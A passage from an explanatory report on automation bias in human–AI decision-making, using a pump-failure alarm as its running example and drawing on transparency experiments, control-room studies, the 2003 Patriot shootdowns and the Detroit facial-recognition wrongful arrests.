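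This fits the theory that people check more when checking is easy, since a missing step makes a solution harder to verify. Leaving something out is therefore not useful in itself, though it might be worthwhile in training, where operators are meant to learn the missing step. During an alarm, the plant should normally show operators everything that helps them check it.

AI systems may involve people better by helping them before there is an answer to accept or reject. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, argues that most systems offer a finished recommendation that the user had no part in producing. If it is wrong, it either misleads the user or disrupts their work. In his experiments, members of the public were especially likely to rely too much on an AI when decisions were difficult and after repeated use. Feature-based explanations did not effectively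 prevent this.

Zhang also studied how pilots decide whether to divert to another airport. He concludes that an AI should support the steps leading up to the decision, offering small pieces of help that pilots can use as they need them. A recommendation can still help, but should come towards the end. Before offering a prediction about the pump, the software might point out when a reading starts to drift, check whether the other pumps show the same change, and work out how long the plant could run without cooling.

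This part of Zhang's work relies largely on qualitative studies, which are good for learning how pilots work and what gets in their way but less useful for estimating how many errors such a system would prevent. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explores a related design in which the AI builds on the user's own reasons for a decision.

#### Questions and contrary evidence

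A reflection machine, as Holmberg and colleagues describe it, is software that uses the data and the user's own analysis to generate Socratic questions, which prompt people to examine their assumptions. If an operator writes "shutting down because of bearing wear", the software might display a question about why the vibration has been flat for six hours.

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines and a second tool they call defeaters. In philosophy, a defeater is information that removes or weakens someone's justification for a belief. It can be evidence against the belief itself, such as a cool bearing when the diagnosis is bearing wear. It can also undermine the source of the belief, as when the operator learns that a technician replaced the motor-current sensor yesterday. Warnings about unusual inputs are of this second kind.

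Both tools should be more useful than a general reminder to think, because they give the operator something specific to consider. They also seem well suited to strong automation bias, in which people defer to the system despite knowing about contrary evidence. A reflection machine would make such an operator explain why the system's output outweighs that evidence, and an operator who has no explanation might realize it.

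When the questions appear can bias operators' decisions. If operators have to justify accepting an alarm but not ignoring it, they have an incentive to ignore it. A fairer design would ask about whichever decision the operator is about to make. Objections, like hedges, help only if they are stronger or more common when the prediction is wrong, but software can find a small objection to almost any alarm.

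Holmberg and colleagues' argument gives designers a reason to try reflection machines, but it is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it provides no estimate of how well they work.

### When does friction reduce errors?

Suppose operators have to accept or reject the pump model's predictions, so every wrong prediction they accept and every right one they reject is an error. Friction reduces the total if:

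share of predictions that are wrong × fall in overreliance > share that are right × rise in underreliance

Here both rates cover every prediction, whatever the operator thought at first. Le and colleagues' results provide realistic values. If operators behaved like the participants in that experiment, the errors per 1,000 predictions would be:

| Predictions that are right | Errors when the panel shows the prediction | Errors when it shows evidence for each option |
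|---|---|---|
| 50% | 458 | 389 |
| 75% | 318 | 316 |
| 90% | 234 | 273 |

Showing only the evidence prevents many errors when the model is poor, but causes extra errors when the model is right more than about 76% of the time. For the version that explained a hidden prediction, the break-even point is about 46%, so it would help only with a model that was wrong more often than right.

Based on Buçinca and colleagues' figures for the first choice, cognitive forcing would neither raise nor lower overall accuracy if the AI were right about 79% of the time. Their AI was right 75% of the time, which would explain why forcing hardly changed overall accuracy. This estimate is rough because it depends on a small loss in accuracy when the AI was right, which could be partly due to chance.

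The break-even point would also move if operators behaved differently with a better model. Operators who know that nine in ten predictions are right might reject fewer of them, with or without friction. The table illustrates the trade-off, but a plant would need to measure its own operators' rates.

Total errors may also be the wrong thing to count. In the pump example, following a false alarm costs $60,000 and rejecting a true one costs $500,000. At the same error rates, hiding the prediction would save money only if fewer than about 27% of alarms were true. It would therefore save money with the model whose alarms are true 15% of the time, but be very expensive with the one whose alarms are true 90% of the time.

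Buçinca and colleagues suggest adding friction only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision, for example when the AI is uncertain. Of the 100 alarms in the vendor's tests, 10 came soon after a sensor replacement, and 7 of those were false. At the rates Le and colleagues report, friction on those 10 would prevent about 1.4 unnecessary shutdowns and cause 0.2 extra missed failures. On the other 90, it would prevent 0.6 unnecessary shutdowns and cause 5.7 extra missed failures.

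Even for the 10 doubtful alarms, the savings and losses would roughly cancel out, because a missed failure is so expensive. The earlier calculation showed that a full inspection is the best response to these alarms. So if the plant slows operators down after a sensor replacement, it should do so by requiring them to inspect the pump. Thinking harder about the same readings won't show whether the new sensor is working.

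## Do these findings hold for operators working under time pressure?

Most of the experiments so far gave people one case at a time and nothing else to do. A control-room operator may have a dozen pumps on the screens, a tank filling and a phone ringing when the red panel lights up. The operator then has less time for each decision, and focusing on one problem leaves less attention for the others.

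Time pressure usually comes from the rest of the plant rather than from the pump itself. After a true alarm, the chance that the pump fails during a ten-second look at the vibration trend is about 1 in 8,640. At the costs used earlier, that delay costs about $52 on average. But suppose a dip in the power supply sets off 20 alarms in ten minutes. A ten-second look at each would take a third of that time, but a two-minute check is possible for only five. Even a careful operator has to accept or ignore the other 15 without a proper check.

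### Showing what the system is doing

Human-factors researchers have long had a proposal for people who supervise automation while it runs. The display should keep showing what the system is doing, why, and what it expects next. They call this agent transparency, where an agent is a system that can act with some independence. Its best-known form is a model by Chen and colleagues, developed for military use. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* sets out its three levels, which might look like this in the plant:

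| Level | What the display shows | Example for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goals and what it proposes to do | Estimating the risk of failure within 24 hours from four sensors |
| 2 | The reasoning behind its advice | The alarm depends on vibration and bearing temperature together |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Vibration will reach the danger limit at about 4 a.m., give or take two hours |

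The vendor of an opaque model could easily supply the first level. A separate program could supply much of the third by extending the vibration trend. Nobody can supply the second level in full for a neural network.

Engineers in some other fields use "transparent" for the opposite quality. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) explain in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* that a remote-controlled robot is transparent in this sense if its operator can forget that it is there. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) interpret the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a failure of this approach. The aircraft's developers had deliberately designed MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, to work without pilots noticing it.

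### Tests with simulated vehicles

Most of the evidence on agent transparency comes from military simulations. Typically, a system proposes which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and the participant accepts or rejects the proposal. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues reported that more transparent displays improved performance without slowing people down or adding to their workload. According to Skraaning and colleagues, however, the effect on trust appeared only in some blocks of trials.

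Later tests of similar tasks had mostly similar results. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people with the more transparent display accepted more of the correct advice and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload. Information about the system's confidence did not improve accuracy.

In all such tests, the extra information came with a recommendation, so it was unclear how much each contributed. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, which asked 142 students to choose the better of two vehicles for each of 120 missions. The right choice depended on how long each vehicle would take, how easily an enemy could detect it and how much fuel it would use. The importance of these factors changed from mission to mission, and obstacles such as traffic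 altered the figures.

One group saw only these raw facts on a map. A second also saw a bar chart of the scores the system calculated for each vehicle, and a third saw the chart and the calculations behind it. Everyone did half of the missions with a recommendation and half without. The recommendation was wrong in 17.5% of missions because the system missed an obstacle or miscalculated its effect. In another 17.5%, the system made a smaller mistake that left the recommendation correct, so people couldn't simply reject the advice whenever they spotted an error.

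| | With a recommendation | Without a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Average time for a correct choice | 16.1 seconds | 17.4 seconds |
| Judged correctly whether the extra information was accurate | 93% | 94% |

People using the system were right more often than the 82.5% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. But they were slightly worse at spotting its errors when it gave a recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues take this as a sign that people examine information more closely when they have to reach the answer themselves. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one extra mistake in 100 missions. The loss could be larger in a control room, because participants knew they would have to judge the information every time and learned afterwards whether they had been right, while operators have neither that expectation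 nor that feedback.

Among people who received recommendations, those who also had the extra information chose better than those who didn't, but there was no significant difference among people without recommendations. The researchers had expected the information to help more when there was no recommendation. However, the two effects did not differ significantly from each other, so this is weak evidence that information needs a recommendation to be useful.

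The layout of the information mattered more than the amount. Correct choices took 14.2 seconds with the map alone, 19.9 with the bar chart, and 15.7 with the chart and the sums. People who saw the chart and the sums were faster than those who saw the chart without them, probably because a symbol above each bar showed which obstacles the system had counted, so they could quickly spot any it had missed.

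This also limits how far the result applies to the pump. The vehicle system did simple arithmetic and displayed it faithfully. The map beside the display showed the figures the system should have used, so people could compare the two and find the mistake. In Fok and Weld's terms, the explanation let them verify the answer. A feature attribution for a neural network would not let operators do this, even if a designer labelled it "level 2". The experiments therefore support showing operators the readings that a prediction depends on.

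### When time or attention runs short

Participants in that experiment had up to a minute for each mission and no other task. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to make the same kind of choice. With the one-minute limit, students who received recommendations took about 16 seconds on average to make a correct choice, so a 12-second limit would have cut many of them short.

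The shorter limit made people's use of the advice less accurate and raised their workload. A more transparent display still helped, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure. This would be expected if the extra information helps by letting people check the advice, since they may miss errors when they don't have time to finish checking. The result also supports the FDA's position that disclosure can't make up for a lack of time in urgent decisions.

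Telling hurried people to slow down may not work either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), which also used a vehicle simulation, whenever their trust in the system was inappropriate, some participants got a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not make their use of the advice more accurate, but a more transparent display did.

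Having several tasks creates a different problem, because people can choose which one to neglect. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) had 30 people control uncrewed aircraft while doing several tasks, one of which came with AI alerts and basic explanations. The researchers varied the workload and the priority of the AI-supported task. As the workload rose, people did worse on that task and relied on the AI more, especially when the task had low priority. They also verified fewer of its alerts, although many were false.

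Task priority affected whether people opened the AI's explanations, but workload had no significant effect. With 30 participants, the study could have missed a modest effect of workload. Still, the result suggests that an explanation behind a button is most useful for problems the operator already considers important. It may therefore do less to prevent omission errors, which usually begin with problems the operator doesn't consider important.

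Alami and colleagues describe the extra reliance as partly sensible, because it freed people for other work. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view of complacency as a way of dividing attention. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats less checking as potentially strategic. To tell whether an operator relied too much on the automation, a plant would have to add up the results of all the operator's tasks. Accepting a false alarm may have been reasonable if the operator was preventing a tank from overflowing at the time.

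*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* argues that under time pressure, a neat explanation can make matters worse by leading people to settle on the model's account of the problem and look only for evidence that supports it. This is plausible, but experiments with hurried participants haven't supported it so far. In Tatasciore and Loft's study, the transparent display was still better than the plain one. However, in Bond's experiment with a fishing task, greater transparency overwhelmed participants without improving their performance or their understanding of the situation.

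One way around this is to let people choose how much explanation they see. Hood (2023), in *The Devil You Don't Know*, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when they could choose how much explanation an AI gave, whichever level they chose. The study did not put them under time pressure, though, and an operator facing 20 alarms may not want another choice. The plant could show a short explanation by default and make the rest available with one click.

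### Tests in control rooms

Students choosing vehicles are very different from operators running a plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments that were much closer to real plant work, in which licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear power station.

The first two concerned automation that controls individual components, such as a valve or a pump. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe transparent displays that showed automatic activity next to the component it affected, along with spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. With these displays, operators reported a lower workload, responded faster when something went wrong, and detected more deviations in the process.

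Messages about what had failed improved operators' situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next) only if they also gave the reason for the failure. Such a reason, for example that a valve closed because a pump upstream had tripped, comes from the known design of the plant, unlike a guess about which inputs most affected a neural network's prediction.

In the third experiment, the automation ran the whole procedure for starting the station from cold, while operators watched and intervened if it got stuck. Some operators had extra displays showing the automation's current step, what it had done, what it would do next, and any alerts. These displays didn't improve situation awareness or help operators complete the start-up. Operators with the displays noticed fewer process deviations and verified less of the system's information than those without them.

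This result should worry anyone who plans to add a status screen to a capable system. Operators may have watched the information about the automation instead of the plant. But the automation in the third experiment did more than in the first two, and the information about it was on separate screens instead of beside the components. Either change could explain the result, so Skraaning and Jamieson only advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts on its own. For the pump, it is safer to put any message about the model beside the pump's readings.

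Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, including this work. Transparency tended to improve performance when people responded to proposals or supervised a system, and workload rose in only two of the studies. Results were less clear when people only monitored. Twelve of the studies used students or other non-experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. Gegoff and colleagues cite other studies in which transparency made people more inclined to agree with the system, so they rejected the same amount of its wrong advice or sometimes less.

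The three-level model is popular, but Skraaning and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it would be premature to treat it as validated. Designers had put the same information at different levels in different displays, so "level 2" in one experiment was not the same as in another. When results conflict, it is unclear whether the model failed or the displays differed.

The study closest to the pump example is of little help. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, Apak (2026) gave press-line operators in a car-parts setting warnings about a hydraulic press, with and without causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. Trust seemed steadier with the fuller display, but only three operators took part, and Apak presents the comparison as exploratory. The study does show that such a comparison can be run with real maintenance data, and a plant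 could repeat it with more people.

### Who chooses the action

Automation can take over different parts of a decision. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided these into four stages:

| What the automation does | Example for the pump |
|---|---|
| Gathers information | Collects the four sensor readings on one screen |
| Analyses it | Lights a panel that reads "failure likely within 24 hours" |
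| Selects an action | Lights a panel that reads "shut down pump" |
| Carries it out | Stops the pump |

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments to examine the effects of automating more of the work. More automation improved performance and reduced workload when it worked, but led to worse performance and poorer situation awareness when it failed. These losses were most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

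This makes sense if people come to understand a situation by working out what to do. An operator who reads "failure likely" still has to think about how the pump is running and what a shutdown would do to the plant. One who reads "shut down pump" can skip that thinking, and so has less understanding to rely on if the instruction is wrong.

Participants in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment were also slightly worse at spotting errors when they had recommendations, though they were more accurate overall. This is compatible with Onnasch and colleagues' result, because the system in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment failed often and participants learned about its failures after every mission. Onnasch and colleagues' result matters most where failures are rare and serious, because recommendations can then improve performance on nearly every shift but worsen it on the shift when the system fails.

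Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such models are useful for design. They write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, human-factors models had been of little use in predicting performance. They prefer to build prototypes and test them. Eighteen experiments are also too few to firmly support a general rule, and they differed in many ways besides the stage of automation.

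For the pump, the finding is a reason to have the panel show a risk and leave the decision to the operator. But changing the wording may not achieve much on its own. If operators have only ever responded to "failure likely" by shutting the pump down, the message is in practice an instruction. Recommendations are better used to suggest a check, such as "measure motor current by hand". An unnecessary check takes five minutes of an electrician's time, which is a much smaller loss than the day's production lost to an unnecessary shutdown.

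Some faults leave no time for anyone to decide. If a shaft can break within seconds of a sudden jump in vibration, a simple automatic cut-out is safer than waiting for an operator to confirm the shutdown. The operator would not have time to check the alarm but might still get the blame.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both of its crew. The Royal Air Force board of inquiry's report, which Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, describes the decision in detail.

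The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic signal that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The crew could have checked little in that minute. Their own communications equipment was still in transit, so they had to contact headquarters by radio through another battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado. Waiting would also have helped, since the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed the crew if the symbol had been correct.

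The classification was poor evidence because the software defined an anti-radiation missile broadly enough to cover weapons from all over the world. The board thought the definition should have reflected the threat from Iraq. As with the pump alarms, a warning's reliability depends on how common the real danger is. The sky over Kuwait was full of coalition aircraft, and such a loose definition was bound to misclassify some of them as missiles.

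The crew followed a wrong classification, which establishes overreliance in this case. Automation bias is only an inference, because the crew may have been doing what its training demanded rather than taking a mental shortcut. The board found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it counted this training among the causes. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, also concluded in 2005 that operators had been trained to trust software built for heavy missile attacks.

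The definition by Jovchevski and colleagues requires contrary evidence to be available, but the missing reply from the Tornado made the false symbol look correct. Patriot operators had noticed display errors, which were a reason to doubt the display in general, but the crew couldn't have used those errors to tell whether this particular symbol was false.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Two such errors within a fortnight suggest a fault in the whole arrangement more than in one crew's judgement. The task force proposed giving operators more involvement and control, which helps only if they also get better information and enough time to use it.

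### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

Police detectives who use facial recognition usually have far more time. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in October 2018. Software had compared a still from the shop's security video with a database of photographs and picked out the one from his old driving licence. The report the detective received carried a warning that the match was only an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest.

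The detective had months to look for other evidence. Police could have asked where Williams was at the time of the theft, or looked for anything else that connected him to the shop. Instead, they put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked him out, and police held him for about 30 hours. Williams later said that he held the picture of the thief beside his face during questioning, and that an officer remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

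The line-up was hardly independent of the first piece of evidence, though it looked like a second. Suppose a database holds ten million people, and one person in a million looks enough like the thief to fool someone who has seen only a blurry video. About ten innocent people in the database would fit. The software is designed to find them, and the contractor would probably pick out whichever one the police showed her.

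In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a facial recognition match and a photo line-up. According to her lawsuit, nobody had described the suspect as pregnant, and the detective used a photograph taken about eight years earlier although a newer one was available. The arrest came less than three weeks after the crime, but that still left plenty of time to compare Woodruff with the suspect in the video. The city's police chief blamed the investigator's work, not the software.

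In both cases, police would have had no reason to suspect these people without the match, so the software's error clearly contributed to the arrests, but it's less clear that automation bias did. The detectives didn't examine evidence within reach, which is consistent with weak automation bias, and the officer's remark to Williams suggests that the match influenced them. But they also had a witness who had chosen the suspect, and detectives made wrongful arrests on that basis long before facial recognition. To separate the effect of automation bias from that of the witness, investigators would need to know whether the same detectives checked more carefully when a tip came from a person.

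A printed warning did not protect Williams, although the detective had ample time to act on it. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone or include them in a line-up because of a facial-recognition match alone. A similar rule in the plant would let operators confirm an alarm with a technician's handheld sensor, but not with the panel's vibration reading if the same sensor caused the alarm.
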